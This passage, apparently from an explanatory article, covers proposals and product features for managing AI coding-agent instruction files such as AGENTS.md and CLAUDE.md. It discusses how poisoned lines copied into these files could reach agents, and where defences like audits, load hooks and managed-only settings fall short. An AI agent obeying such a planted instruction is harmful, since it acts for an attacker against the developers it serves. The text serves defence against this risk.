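Researchers made several proposals in 2026, mostly to make the files more complete and consistent. Shanto and colleagues propose a template with 16 kinds of section, including one on security and one on ownership, which names the people responsible. Security sections appear in 29.9 per cent of files and ownership sections in 18.8 per cent, averaged over four formats. The template has no section for recording where copied text came from. A developer could use the ownership section to find out whom to ask about a strange instruction, but an attacker can write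 any name there.

The proposed template consists of headings and advice, so it would standardise the structure of instruction files without spreading finished instructions. Developers would still have to write the text themselves or have a model write it. When Shanto and colleagues had a model write such sections using examples, only 19.4 per cent fully matched what the projects' developers had meant. Developers who want reliable instructions with little effort will probably keep copying existing ones.

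Shanto and colleagues also suggest that vendors build tools to find overlapping and inconsistent guidance. Galster and colleagues recommend keeping the shared instructions in AGENTS.md and reducing other files to adapters that refer to it. This would avoid conflicting copies, but a poisoned line in AGENTS.md would then reach every agent the team uses.

For now, teams have to rely on features of individual products. Claude Code can run a hook whenever it loads an instruction file, to record which file it loaded, when and why. After an incident, a team could use these records to check whether a poisoned CLAUDE.md or rules file had reached the model, which they couldn't tell from the repository alone. Claude Code also removes block-level comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives the text, so a team could record a copied template's source in a comment without taking up space in the model's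 input.

Since September 2026, Claude Code has also offered an audit that checks a project's instructions for outdated advice, references to missing files and contradictions. It covers AGENTS.md as well as CLAUDE.md and changes nothing without the user's consent. Anthropic doesn't list hostile instructions among the problems the audit looks for. The audit might flag a poisoned line that contradicted the project's own rules, but it probably wouldn't flag one that looked like an ordinary extra step.

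An organisation can set Claude Code to load only its centrally managed instructions. This would stop a poisoned AGENTS.md from loading automatically, but it would also stop the project's legitimate guidance from doing so. The setting has no effect on other vendors' agents that read the same file.
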